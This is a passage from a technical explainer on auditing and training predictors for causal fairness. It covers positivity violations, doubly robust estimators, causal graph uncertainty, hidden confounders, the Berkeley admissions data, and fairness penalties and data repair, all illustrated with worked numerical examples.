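Averaging and weighting both need people with each value of A in every stratum, a requirement known as overlap or positivity. Suppose none of the 500 younger students at the university had a registered disability. The records would then contain no evidence of how disability affects younger students' other features, or of the predictions they would therefore receive under do(A = 1). Their pass rate under that intervention could be anything from 0 to 1, so the rate for the whole class could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. The difference in pass rate between the two interventions could then range from 5 percentage points in favour of students with a disability to 45 points against them.

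Software may still report a single figure, possibly with no warning. The 200 older students with a disability each have a weight of 2.5, and 100 of them pass. Dividing their 250 weighted passes by the class size of 1,000 gives a rate of 0.25, which assumes that all the missing students failed. Dividing by the total weight of 500 gives 0.50, which assumes that the missing students passed at the same rate as the older ones. The reported gap would be 0.45 with the first method and 0.20 with the second.

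*Toward New Directions in Human Biology* distinguishes two reasons for missing overlap. Some combinations are impossible. For example, a person born without a uterus cannot have a hysterectomy, so the effect of having one is undefined for that person. Other combinations are possible but rare or absent in the sample, and more data can fix only this second problem. *Augmented Weighted Estimators Dealing with Practical Positivity Violation to Causal inferences* explains that weighting is prone to bias with such samples, even if both groups exist in every stratum of the wider population.

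A common response is to drop the people who have no counterparts. Here, the auditor would compare only students over 50 and find a gap of 0.10. This equals the original gap for the whole class only because the example's predictor penalises disability equally at both ages. As *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* notes, excluding people generally changes the quantity being estimated, so the auditor should report the result as a gap for students over 50.

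Fixing admissible attributes makes missing combinations more likely. In the earlier example of College II, admission depends only on qualification, and the ten men who apply to Department 1 are all qualified. To estimate the effect of sending everyone there, an auditor who adjusts for qualification gives each of these men a weight of 10. Dividing by their total weight gives an admission rate of 100% for men, because the department has no unqualified male applicants to lower it. The same method gives 50% for women. The auditor would therefore report a 50-point gap at a college that treats equally qualified men and women the same.

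If a trained model makes the admission decisions using only gender, department and qualification, the auditor can test it on an unqualified man applying to Department 1, even though the records contain no such applicant. The model rejects him, and the estimated gap disappears. Lack of overlap is therefore a smaller problem for auditing a predictor than for studying human decisions. It remains a problem when the predictor has other inputs that A affects, because the auditor doesn't know what values to enter for kinds of applicants missing from the records.

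### Doubly robust estimation

Averaging fails if the model of predictions is wrong, and weighting fails if the model of A is wrong. A doubly robust estimator combines them so that only one of the two has to be right. For a yes-or-no prediction, the standard version estimates the rate under do(A = a) as

(1/n) Σᵢ [m(a, zᵢ) + wᵢ(Ŷᵢ − m(a, zᵢ))].

Here m(a, z) is the modelled average prediction for people with A = a and Z = z, and wᵢ is the inverse probability weight, which is zero for anyone with a different value of A. The auditor has to estimate m even though the predictor is known, because m also averages over the remaining features. The first term is the estimate from averaging, and the second corrects it using the weighted differences between the actual predictions and m.

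Suppose the auditor's model of predictions ignores age and gives every student with a disability a pass rate of 0.54. The model is 0.16 too low for the 50 younger students and 0.04 too high for the 200 older ones. With the correct weights, the correction is

(50 × 10 × 0.16 − 200 × 2.5 × 0.04) / 1000 = 0.06,

which brings the estimate to the right answer of 0.60. If the model of predictions is correct and the weights ignore age instead, the errors within each age group average zero, so the wrong weights do no harm.

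| Model of predictions | Model of disability | Rate under do(A = 0) | Rate under do(A = 1) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses age | Uses age | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Ignores age | Uses age | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Uses age | Ignores age | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Ignores age | Ignores age | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.18 |

In practice, both models are usually a little wrong, but the method still helps because the bias depends on the product of their errors. If the estimated probability of A is off by 10% and the modelled prediction is off by 0.05, the bias is only about 0.005. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) derives such a product for an estimator of demographic parity. It also cautions that when one model is wrong, a 95% confidence interval may not contain the true value 95% of the time, even if the estimate is correct.

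*Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance* (2026) uses this estimator and a related one, targeted minimum loss-based estimation, for its main analysis, with plain averaging and weighting as checks. *PopResume* (2026) applies doubly robust estimation to AI systems that screen résumés. It splits the data into parts, fits the models on all but one part, calculates the estimate on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. This procedure, called cross-fitting, prevents a flexible model from looking accurate just because it has memorised the records used to test it.

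These examples estimate averages, but the method extends to whole distributions. *Doubly Robust Kernel Statistics for Testing Distributional Treatment Effects* (2022) replaces the outcome in the formula with its kernel representation, and proves that the estimate approaches the true value if either model approaches the truth. *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* (2026) builds on this to estimate the MMD between two interventional distributions. An auditor could use it to detect score distributions with equal averages but different spreads.

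Getting one of the two models right does not help if the adjustment set is wrong, because both models use the same set. Pearl similarly describes propensity scores as an efficient way to calculate the adjustment formula, not a remedy for choosing the wrong variables. If the university had never recorded age, all of these methods would estimate the gap as 0.18.

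## Estimating the gap when the graph is partly unknown or a cause is hidden

So far the auditor has had a correct graph showing what to adjust for. In practice, the auditor often has to learn part of the graph from the same records used to estimate the gap. Those records can show that two variables are associated without showing which one affects the other, and the gap can depend on the direction of the effect. The records may also leave out a variable that affects several of the others.

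### Graphs that fit the data equally well

In the version of the university example where the predictor uses age (Z) and late work (L), it predicts a pass with probability 0.85 − 0.2Z − 0.5L. Age affects registered disability (A), which affects late work, so the graph is the chain Z → A → L. Suppose the auditor has the records but does not know the graph.

In the records, 18% of older students hand in the first assignment late, against 12% of younger ones. But within each age group, 30% of students with a disability are late and 10% of those without one. Three of the four ways to draw one arrow between age and disability and another between disability and late work fit this pattern.

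| Graph | Fits the records? | Adjust for | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z → A → L | Yes | Age | 0.10 |
| Z ← A → L | Yes | Nothing | 0.18 |
| Z ← A ← L | Yes | Late work | 0.08 |
| Z → A ← L | No | Age and late work | 0 |

If Z → A ← L were the true graph, disability would be a collider. Age and late work would then be unrelated in the class as a whole but related among students with the same disability status, which is the reverse of what the records show. The other three graphs imply the same independences, so collecting more records of this kind would not help choose among them.

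Graphs with the same independences form an equivalence class. To recognise such classes easily, Li and colleagues use Pearl's theorem that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same v-structures. A v-structure is a pair of arrows pointing into one variable from two others that have no edge between them, as in Z → A ← L.

A completed partially directed acyclic graph (CPDAG) represents a class of graphs in one drawing. It shows an edge as an arrow if the edge points the same way in every graph in the class, and as a plain line, called an undecided edge, if the direction varies. The CPDAG for the university is Z — A — L.

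Background knowledge can settle the direction of some of the lines. If the auditor knows that late work does not cause a registered disability, the graph becomes Z — A → L, and the gap is either 0.10 or 0.18. Knowing that disability cannot change a person's age is more useful here because it settles both lines. It gives Z → A, and the other edge must then be A → L, because L → A would create the v-structure that the records rule out. When the auditor has worked out all such consequences, the result is a maximally oriented partially directed acyclic graph (MPDAG).

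To build one for their data on 395 school students, Zuo and colleagues first learned a CPDAG with a program that searches for the class of graphs that best fits the data. They then specified that age affects which school a student attends and whether the student gets extra support there, and that nothing in the data affects sex. For their loan data, they specified only that age comes before every other variable.

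An analyst can sometimes get a single graph by assuming more about the equations, for example that each variable is a function of its parents plus separate noise. Chikahara warns that a fairness guarantee may fail if such assumptions are wrong.

### Which undecided edges matter

The learned graph covers only the features, because the prediction does not exist until somebody trains a predictor. Zuo and colleagues add the prediction afterwards, with an arrow from every feature to it. They prove that the result is still an MPDAG and that adding the prediction does not orient any of the undirected edges. This is because a variable with no outgoing arrows can only help to orient edges that touch it, and all of the prediction's edges already have a direction.

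They then prove that the interventional distribution can be calculated exactly when no undecided edge connects a variable that the intervention sets with a variable that it does not. For the basic condition, this means that A can have no undecided edges. The graph Z — A → L fails because the edge between age and disability is undecided.

The auditor can still estimate the gap when edges between other variables are undecided, by treating the variables they connect as a block. In the school data, the mother's job, the mother's education and the father's education form one block. Zuo and colleagues estimate a single joint distribution for these three variables, given the variables with arrows into the block. Intervening on sex does not change this distribution, whichever way the arrows inside the block point.

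Fixing admissible attributes changes which edges matter. If the undecided edge joins A to an admissible attribute, the intervention sets both ends, so the edge's direction no longer matters. But an undecided edge between the admissible attribute and another feature, which was harmless before, is now a problem. An auditor may therefore be able to calculate the gap with strength fixed but not the total gap, or the other way round. If the intervention fixes every feature, no undecided edge matters, which is why flipping an input field needs no graph.

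The word "exactly" in this result relies on the assumption that the prediction may depend on every feature. If the university's predictor ignored age and used only late work, the gap in Z — A → L would be 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 whichever way the line between age and disability pointed. So it is worth checking which features a finished predictor uses before giving up on an exact answer.

Zuo and colleagues show that under the same condition, when no undecided edge touches A, every other feature is a descendant of A in all of the equivalent graphs or in none of them. If an undecided edge touches A, the variable at its other end is a descendant in some of the equivalent graphs and not in others.

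When the condition fails, Zuo and colleagues list every valid way to orient the edges that cause the problem, calculate the gap for each, and take the average. They tried this on four simulated graphs with two, four, two and nine valid orientations. For Z — A — L the average is (0.10 + 0.18 + 0.08) / 3 = 0.12, which is not the gap in any of the three graphs. Averaging gives each orientation equal weight, a choice the data can neither support nor contradict.

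### Taking the worst case

Li and colleagues use the largest gap instead of the average. They also avoid listing whole graphs, which quickly becomes impossible as the number of variables grows. Since adjusting for A's parents is enough, they only need to list the sets of variables that could be A's parents:

1. Find the variables joined to A by undecided edges, and take each possible subset of them, including the empty one.
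2. Orient the edges from the subset into A, and the other undecided edges away from A.
3. Discard the subset if this creates a new v-structure at A. With background knowledge, also discard it if it creates a cycle of three arrows.
4. Add the variables that already have arrows into A, and estimate the effect of A by weighting with the resulting set.

For Z — A — L, the subsets are the empty set, age, late work, and both. Step 3 discards the last one. The other three give gaps of 0.18, 0.10 and 0.08, so the worst case is 0.18.

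The list of possible parent sets is often short. If ten variables have undecided edges to A and no two of them are connected, at most one can be a parent, so there are only 11 possible sets. But if all ten are connected to one another, a CPDAG allows all 1,024 subsets.

If the true parent set is on the list, the true gap cannot be larger than the worst case, but it can be larger than the average. For example, if disability affected both age and late work, the gap would be 0.18 and the average would understate it by a third.

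Using the worst case can penalise fair predictors. For example, the university's predictor that uses age but not disability has a true gap of zero, but its gap is 0.08 in any graph where disability affects age. A developer who trained against the worst case would therefore penalise the use of age because of a graph that nobody believes. Specifying that disability does not affect age would prevent this, so it makes sense to add all background knowledge that is certain before listing the sets.

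### Grouping variables into clusters

Learning a graph over many variables requires many statistical tests, and their errors accumulate. Chikahara reduces the number of tests by grouping the variables into clusters and learning a graph over the clusters. For the Adult census data, marital status and household relationship form one cluster, and education and native country form another. An arrow runs from one cluster to another if any variable in the first affects any variable in the second.

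Arrows between clusters give less information than arrows between variables. Suppose a cluster of medical results contains blood pressure and hearing, which are unrelated. Age affects blood pressure, and an applicant's previous job affects hearing. Neither result depends on both causes, so comparing people with the same results does not create an association between age and previous job. In the cluster graph, however, both arrows point to the medical results, which therefore look like a collider.

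Each such trio of clusters in the cluster graph therefore has a label showing whether adjusting for the middle cluster separates the outer two, connects them, or leaves them unconnected. Extra marks show exceptions. For example, a connection mark identifies another cluster that would connect the outer two if the analyst adjusted for it.

Chikahara proves that a subset of the clusters with undecided edges to A could be A's parents if and only if it meets two requirements:

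- Any two clusters in the subset are either joined to each other, or have a label showing that adjusting for A would not connect them.
- No chain of arrows leads from a cluster left out of the subset to one inside it, since this would complete a cycle through A.

The first requirement is looser than the rule for single variables. For instance, if the sensitive cluster contains disability and nationality, age could affect disability and birthplace could affect nationality. Age and birthplace can then both be parents of the cluster even if they are unconnected.

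A list of parent sets is not always enough with clusters, because adjusting for a parent that appears in a connection mark can open a new path. The algorithm starts from each such parent and works outwards through the graph, adding clusters to block the paths it finds. Sometimes it reaches a possible collider that has a possible descendant already in the adjustment set. Adjusting for that cluster could open the path if it really is a descendant, but the undecided edges may make it impossible to tell whether it is. In that case, the algorithm returns "FAIL" instead of an adjustment set.

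After a failure, the analyst splits the clusters named in connection marks into single variables, learns the graph again and repeats the search. Enough rounds of this produce an ordinary graph over variables, for which A's parents are always sufficient. Chikahara's experiments never needed more than one round of splitting. Some of the denser simulated graphs still had as many as 64 adjustment sets, but the average number fell as the graphs became denser. This is because only undecided edges at A add adjustment sets, and splitting clusters often settled some of those edges.

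Clustering can also lose information about the direction of edges. In Chikahara's hiring example, the graph over single variables has one edge at the sensitive attributes whose direction is undecided, and the cluster graph has two. The analyst must also choose clusters whose effects on each other do not form a cycle. When Chikahara broke this rule in simulations, the method no longer clearly outperformed the alternatives. The Open University data do not test the clustering, since every feature there is its own cluster.

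### How often the learned graph is right

Li and colleagues measured how well their method finds the right adjustment sets on simulated data, where the true graph is known. Precision is the share of the method's answers that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that it found. The first column shows the percentage of the true graph's edges that they gave the method as background knowledge.

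| Edges supplied | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.438 | 0.265 |
| 10% | 0.438 | 0.265 |
| 20% | 0.466 | 0.274 |
| 30% | 0.580 | 0.329 |
| 40% | 0.642 | 0.353 |
| 50% | 0.742 | 0.400 |

These results are poor even with half the edges supplied, and few auditors could supply half of a correct graph for real people. Li and colleagues also inserted the supplied edges regardless of what the learning program had found, so the improvement comes from correcting the program's mistakes as well as from settling the directions of edges.

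With no edges supplied, precision averages 0.438 with a standard deviation of 0.489. The largest possible standard deviation for numbers between 0 and 1 with that average is about 0.496, so precision must have been close to either 0 or 1 on most graphs. An auditor with a single data set would probably get an answer that is almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong, without knowing which.

Low precision puts wrong sets on the list, which can raise the maximum but never lower it, so the penalty may be stricter than necessary. Low recall can invalidate the worst-case guarantee, because leaving out a set can bring the maximum below the true gap.

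The predictor that favours older students, for example, has an observed gap of 0.02 and a true gap of 0.10. Suppose the auditor knows that late work does not affect disability, but has so few records that the program misses the link between age and disability. The only set left on the list is then the empty one, so the reported worst case is 0.02. Li and colleagues say that an inaccurate graph "may lead to mild violations" of fairness. Here the true gap is five times the reported worst case, and a recall of 0.4 gives little reason to expect only mild violations.

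Zuo and colleagues mostly avoided this problem in their simulations by deriving the CPDAG from the true graph. When they learned it from data, for graphs with 10 and 20 variables, they found similar trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. This result is reassuring about their training method, but it does not show how many edges in the learned CPDAG were correct.

Chikahara compared the cluster method with learning a graph over single variables and then grouping the variables into clusters. With 45 variables in 15 clusters, the cluster method made fewer errors in the edges and was much faster. Chikahara cautions that the comparison is not entirely fair, because grouping the variables afterwards need not give the correct cluster graph even if every statistical test is right.

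### Hidden common causes

All three methods assume that no unrecorded variable affects two of the recorded ones. Zuo and colleagues explain that programs that learn graphs have difficulty without this assumption, and Li and colleagues list hidden variables as a limitation.

If the university records leave out age, the auditor can measure only the observed gap. The interventional gap is 0.10 for both predictors, but the observed gap is 0.18 for the original predictor and 0.02 for the one that favours older students.

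Taking the worst case over equivalent graphs does not protect against a hidden cause. Suppose a predictor repeats the result of a placement test, and that result is affected by both disability and age, which is missing from the data. Among students over 50, 80% of those without a disability pass the test and 70% of those with one do. For younger students the figures are 60% and 50%. The true gap is 0.10, but the auditor sees pass rates of 0.68 and 0.66 and an edge between disability and the test whose direction is undecided. The estimated gap is 0.02 if disability affects the test and zero if the test affects disability, so the worst case is 0.02. This is below the true gap because neither graph includes age.

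The auditor can still estimate the gap despite some hidden causes. If age affects the prediction only through recorded features that disability does not affect, the auditor can adjust for those features. For example, British students who took O-levels are older than those who took GCSEs, which replaced O-levels in 1988. If age affected the prediction only through the type of school certificate, adjusting for certificate type would be enough. Estimation is difficult when a hidden cause affects the same features as A, as in the placement test.

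*Beyond traditional assumptions* is right to be pessimistic about detecting hidden causes from the data.

*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) describes the absence of hidden causes as the most common untestable assumption. In the university example, without a record of age, we can't tell whether the gap between pass rates of 0.72 and 0.54 comes from a disability effect of 0.10 plus an effect of age, or from a disability effect of 0.18 alone.

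### Bounding the effect of a hidden cause

An auditor who cannot rule out a hidden cause can still work out how much difference it could make. If the auditor sets no limit on the hidden cause's strength, the range of possible gaps is usually too wide to be useful. In the class of 1,000, 135 students with a disability pass, and nobody knows how many of the other 750 would have passed if they had a disability, so the pass rate under do(A = 1) could be anywhere from 0.135 to 0.885. By the same reasoning, the rate under do(A = 0) lies between 0.54 and 0.79. The gap could be anywhere from 0.345 in favour of students with a disability to 0.655 against them.

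A sensitivity analysis narrows this range by assuming a limit on how strong the hidden cause is. Suppose the hidden cause is a yes-or-no characteristic that changes the pass rate by the same amount for everyone. The error in the measured gap is then that amount multiplied by the difference in how common the characteristic is in the two groups. For age, the error was 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

| Largest effect on the pass rate | Largest difference between the groups | Possible gap |
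|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.16 to 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.26 |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0 to 0.36 |

The last row shows how strong an unrecorded characteristic would have to be to account for the whole measured gap of 0.18. The auditor cannot tell from the data whether one that strong is likely to exist, but people who know the students may be able to judge.

In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) developed a more general version for counterfactual fairness. They assume that each variable is a possibly nonlinear function of its parents plus noise. For a given amount of hidden confounding, they calculate the largest difference between two counterfactually fair predictors, one of them biased by the confounding. They can do this quickly with a series of simple formulas when the confounding involves two variables, but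 with more variables they search for the worst case numerically.

This result does not directly bound the interventional gap. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* suggests that similar ideas could be adapted to average causal effects, which are easier to handle because they do not require working out what would have happened to each individual. Schröder and colleagues (2024) also developed a sensitivity analysis for the fairness of prediction models. According to *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025), this analysis covers hidden causes that affect the sensitive attribute, as age does in the university example.

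### A test on the Berkeley admissions data

Bhadane and colleagues study a hidden cause elsewhere in the graph. In 1973, Berkeley's graduate school admitted about 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. The statistician Peter Bickel and colleagues found no significant difference between men's and women's admission rates within most departments, and concluded that the admissions committees showed no pattern of discrimination.

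William Kruskal, another statistician, objected that something unrecorded, such as an applicant's state of residence, could affect both the choice of department and the decision. Comparing men and women within a department would then be misleading, as in College II, where qualification affected both. Bhadane and colleagues allow for such a cause but assume that nothing hidden affects sex. The total gap is therefore still the observed difference of about 10 percentage points, but the gap with the department fixed is uncertain.

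Let G stand for sex, D for department and Y for the decision, with Y = 1 for admission. If sex has no direct effect on the decision, then for every department d,

max_g P(D = d, Y = 1 | G = g) + max_g P(D = d, Y = 0 | G = g) ≤ 1.

To see why, imagine sending every applicant to department d. If sex has no direct effect, the department would admit the same share of men as of women. The share of all men who actually apply there and get in cannot exceed the share it would admit. Likewise, the share of all women who actually apply there and are turned down cannot exceed the share it would reject. The shares it would admit and reject add up to 1, so the two observed shares cannot add up to more than 1. The same holds with the sexes reversed.

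Under the assumptions, a sum above 1 would therefore be evidence of direct discrimination. A sum of 1 or less is inconclusive. Bhadane and colleagues prove that whenever the inequality holds for every department, some model with a hidden cause and no direct effect of sex fits the data perfectly.

They tested the inequality on data from Berkeley's six largest departments. They drew a million sets of probabilities consistent with the data, and every set satisfied the inequality. They conclude that the fairness of the admissions is "undecidable" from these data.

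The test result could hardly have been different, because none of the six departments attracted more than a third of the men or a third of the women in the data. The sum could therefore not exceed two-thirds, however the departments had treated women. The inequality can fail only if a department attracts more than half of the applicants of at least one sex, and even then it is easy to satisfy. In College I, 80% of women apply to Department 1, which would admit 80% of men and 20% of women if everyone applied there. The sum for that department is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80, so the college passes.

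Bhadane and colleagues also give bounds on the gap with the department fixed. With G = 1 for women, the difference between women's and men's admission rates lies between

P(Y = 1, D = d | G = 1) + P(Y = 0, D = d | G = 0) − 1

and

1 − P(Y = 0, D = d | G = 1) − P(Y = 1, D = d | G = 0).

For Department 1 of College I, the bounds are 0.16 + 0.04 − 1 = −0.80 and 1 − 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.20. The true difference is −0.60. From the bounds alone, an auditor could rule out a large advantage for women, but not equal treatment. The range is wider for less popular departments, because the data show how those departments treat fewer of the applicants. At Berkeley, the range would be at least 1.33 wide, out of a possible 2, for each of the six departments.

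## Training predictors to reduce the gap

A developer who can estimate the gap can also train a predictor to reduce it. They can restrict the predictor's inputs, penalise the gap during training, alter the training data, or use a model already trained on simulated data to remove the attribute's influence. Each of these methods usually makes the predictor somewhat less accurate, at least when accuracy is measured against past outcomes.

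### Choosing the inputs

The obvious first step is to delete the sensitive attribute. To see why this is not enough, take the earlier hiring model again, where A = 1 for women and the strength score is

S = 60 − 8A + 5E + U_S.

Suppose half the applicants are women, U_S has a standard deviation of 4, and the employer trains a predictor on supervisors' past ratings:

Y = 0.5S + 3E − 2A.

The supervisors rate women 2 points lower than men with the same strength and training. A linear regression on all three variables copies this formula, so its gap is 0.5 × 8 + 2 = 6 points against women. If the employer deletes gender and retrains, the regression gives

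Ŷ = 0.625S + 2.375E + a constant,

and the gap is 0.625 × 8 = 5 points. Crossing gender out of the old formula would have left a gap of 4. Retraining brings back one of the two points that the supervisors took off, because a low strength score is now also a clue that the applicant is a woman.

The benefit of deleting the sensitive attribute A depends on how A affects the prediction. Li and colleagues found that deleting race from the COMPAS data reduced their measure of unfairness only from 0.273 to 0.269. Deleting disability from the Open University data reduced it from 0.088 to 0.031.

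A safer rule is to use only admissible attributes and variables that are not descendants of A. Zuo and colleagues prove that such a predictor is always fair under the fixed-set condition. The structural equations show why:

1. The equation for a non-descendant contains only its parents and its own noise.
2. None of those parents can be A or a descendant of A, since the variable would then be a descendant too.
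3. The value of A therefore never enters the calculation of the non-descendants. With the same noise, they take the same values under do(A = a) and do(A = a′).
4. The admissible attributes are also the same, because both interventions fix them at x_ad.
5. Any function of these inputs therefore has the same distribution under both interventions.

The earlier theorem about directed paths implies that the predictor is also justifiably fair. In the hiring example, the employer can use both strength and training if strength is admissible, but only training otherwise.

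Meeting this guarantee can make a predictor much less accurate. Chikahara measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person with a positive outcome gets a higher score than one with a negative outcome. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On the Adult data, a predictor using every feature reached 0.874, while one using only the non-descendants of gender and race reached 0.709. On German credit records, the AUC fell from 0.762 to 0.582, not much better than guessing. In the loan data that Zuo and colleagues use, the rule leaves no inputs because every other variable in their graph is a descendant of age.

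The proof also assumes that the developer knows which variables are descendants. Li and colleagues tested the rule on simulated data, using graphs learned from the same data. In one setting with ten variables, the rule reduced average unfairness only from 0.195 to 0.128 with learned graphs, but reduced it to zero with the true graph.

### Adding the gap to the training loss

Training normally minimises a loss, which measures how far predictions are from recorded outcomes. Penalty training minimises

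average loss + λ × gap,

where λ is a number that the developer chooses. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training, and a larger λ puts more weight on fairness. The predictor can keep all its features, including A.

The hiring example has an exact solution. The best predictor keeps the weights on strength and training from the supervisors' formula and changes only the weight on gender. If the remaining gap is g, its predictions miss the ratings by (6 − g)/2 points, too low for men and too high for women, so training minimises

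(6 − g)² / 4 + λg.

The solution is g = 6 − 2λ until the gap reaches zero at λ = 3. If the penalty uses the squared gap instead, the solution is g = 6 / (1 + 4λ), which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero.

| λ | Remaining gap, penalty λ × gap | Remaining gap, penalty λ × gap² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.15 |

The same λ can therefore mean very different things in two papers, even before any difference in the units of the loss.

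At λ = 3 the average squared error is 9. A predictor that uses only training also has no gap, but its squared error is 13, because it cannot use differences in strength among people of the same sex. The penalised predictor uses them and cancels the effect of gender by adding 4 points to every woman's score. This is the earlier predictor with a bonus, which fails the fixed-set condition if strength is admissible. An employer who considers strength a fair criterion should therefore penalise the gap with strength fixed.

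Real predictors have no such formula, so the program estimates the gap during training and adjusts the predictor in small steps to reduce it. Zuo and colleagues estimate the gap by simulation. Chikahara estimates it by weighting, in batches of 256 people. When several adjustment sets are possible, Chikahara uses a smooth approximation to the largest gap, because an ordinary maximum can change too abruptly for this kind of training.

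Li and colleagues train a second model to estimate τ, the effect of A on the prediction for people with given features. They do this for each possible adjustment set and penalise the worst average of

max(|τ| − C, 0),

where C is a tolerance below which effects are free. The program alternates between updating the two models, because the effects change whenever the predictor does. An advantage of this penalty is that a positive effect for some people cannot cancel a negative effect for others.

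### What the penalty experiments found

Chikahara compared the three penalties on real data. The table gives the results for Adult, with the mean and spread over 20 random seeds.

| Predictor | AUC | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| All features, no penalty | 0.874 ± 0.004 | 0.030 ± 0.024 |
| Gender and race deleted | 0.805 ± 0.049 | 0.018 ± 0.014 |
| Non-descendants only | 0.709 ± 0.009 | 0.000 ± 0.000 |
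| Penalty of Zuo and colleagues | 0.812 ± 0.006 | 0.015 ± 0.012 |
| Penalty of Li and colleagues | 0.764 ± 0.002 | 0.015 ± 0.008 |
| Penalty of Chikahara | 0.829 ± 0.021 | 0.014 ± 0.010 |

The new method has the best averages among the three penalties, but the evidence that it is fairer than the other two is very weak. Its average unfairness is only 0.001 lower, about a tenth of the spread between runs. Its average AUC is 0.017 higher than that of the penalty of Zuo and colleagues. This difference is probably more than chance variation between seeds, although the spreads overlap, so either method could score higher on a single run. Deleting gender and race achieved most of the reduction in unfairness without any penalty.

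The case for the new method is stronger on the German credit data, where its penalty cut unfairness from 0.173 ± 0.011 to 0.065 ± 0.008 while the AUC fell only from 0.762 to 0.760. The next best penalty reduced unfairness to 0.082. On the Open University data, the new method cut unfairness from 0.061 to 0.001 and the AUC fell from 0.697 to 0.660, but deleting the disability attribute had already reduced unfairness to 0.004.

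These comparisons also favour the new method because the score is a reweighted MMD, which is close to what its penalty minimises, whereas Li and colleagues minimise something else. The score also depends on the causal graph, so if the Adult graph is wrong, even the zero for non-descendants is wrong. Chikahara took the graphs from earlier papers and acknowledges that the true ones are unknown.

Li and colleagues report the following unfairness scores, which are paired differences and so not comparable with the MMD scores above.

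| Data and sensitive attribute | No penalty | Attribute deleted | Penalty of Zuo and colleagues | Penalty of Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 0.273 ± 0.048 | 0.269 ± 0.052 | 0.190 ± 0.120 | 0.179 ± 0.011 |
| Adult, sex | 0.506 ± 0.021 | 0.409 ± 0.029 | 0.155 ± 0.009 | 0.171 ± 0.021 |
| Open University, disability | 0.088 ± 0.024 | 0.031 ± 0.058 | 0.027 ± 0.020 | 0.024 ± 0.018 |

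Both penalties clearly beat deletion on Adult, and probably on COMPAS. On the Open University data, the differences between deletion and the two penalties are far smaller than the spreads. On Adult, Li and colleagues' method is more accurate but less fair than Zuo and colleagues' method, although Li and colleagues say theirs consistently outperforms it.

Their penalty improves accuracy on real data, which is odd. The typical prediction error (root mean squared error) falls from 0.433 without the penalty to 0.375 with it on Adult, and from 0.256 to 0.219 on COMPAS. A penalty restricts what a model can learn, so it should not improve accuracy unless the unrestricted model was overfitting or badly trained. In the same paper's simulations with continuous outcomes, the unrestricted model always had the lowest error. The improvement on real data is therefore probably due more to how the unrestricted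 model was trained than to any benefit of fairness.

On the Open University data, the errors range from 0.491 to 0.503. If outcomes run from 0 to 1, as the predictions in the paper's plots do, predicting 0.5 for every student would give an error of at most 0.5. These models had apparently learned very little about which students do well, and it is easy to make such an uninformative predictor fair.

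The results on real data are also partly simulated. Li and colleagues learned a class of graphs from the data, drew one at random and treated it as the truth. They then split the data into 100 batches and learned a new graph from each. COMPAS has 6,172 records, so each of its graphs was learned from about 62 people. The experiment is a reasonable test of whether the method works with badly learned graphs in a population somewhat like the real one. I don't think it shows that the method reduces the effect of race on actual COMPAS predictions, because a different random draw could have given race a different set of descendants.

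The ranking of the methods also depends on who evaluates them. In experiments by Li and colleagues, their method is more accurate on Adult than that of Zuo and colleagues, but in Chikahara's experiments it is less accurate, with an AUC of 0.764 against 0.812. On the German data, it has an unfairness of 0.151, worse than the 0.101 from deleting gender and age. Each method ranks first overall in its own paper, which is common in machine learning and a good reason to wait for an independent comparison.

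Simulations with known equations give firmer evidence that penalties work in principle. Zuo and colleagues generated ten random graphs at each of four sizes, from 5 to 30 variables, and trained predictors with λ between 0 and 100. At some values of λ, the predictors had about as small a gap as those using only non-descendants and about as low an error as those using every feature. The researchers usually found a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but none was apparent in one set of simulations with admissible attributes.

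A penalty meant to reduce unfairness can increase it. In Chikahara's simulations of densely connected graphs with 45 variables and linear equations, the penalty of Zuo and colleagues gave an unfairness of 0.302, compared with 0.061 without a penalty. The program probably learned the wrong graph, so training reduced the gap estimated from that graph but widened the real one. A developer with real data would see only that the estimated gap had shrunk.

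### Repairing the training data

Salimi and colleagues leave the training procedure alone and change the data. Their system, Capuchin, adds and removes rows until

Y is independent of (A, I) given X_ad,

where I stands for the inadmissible features. Among people with the same admissible attributes, the sensitive attribute and the inadmissible features then carry no information about the recorded outcome. A classifier that learns these data accurately will base its predictions on the admissible attributes alone, which makes it justifiably fair.

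The user must sort features into admissible and inadmissible but does not need a causal graph. As a result, Capuchin treats any feature left off the admissible list as a possible source of unfairness, even if A does not affect it. If the list were empty, the repaired outcomes would be unrelated to every feature, and a predictor would have nothing to learn.

For an example, take 100 people in an income data set who have the same age, education, occupation and working hours.

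| | High income, before | Low income, before | High income, after | Low income, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 men | 36 | 24 | 27 | 33 |
| 40 women | 9 | 31 | 18 | 22 |

Overall, 45 of the 100 have a high income, so the repair gives both sexes a rate of 45%. It removes nine high-income men and nine low-income women, and adds nine low-income men and nine high-income women. Capuchin repeats this for every combination of admissible values.

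This is the simplest of its repair methods. Another turns the task into a logic problem, with one yes-or-no variable for each row that the repaired data might contain. Strict rules enforce the independence, and weaker ones favor keeping the original rows. Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large data set, but repairing Adult's roughly 48,000 rows took 12 to 40 seconds. The user can also repair the data partially by enforcing only some of the strict rules.

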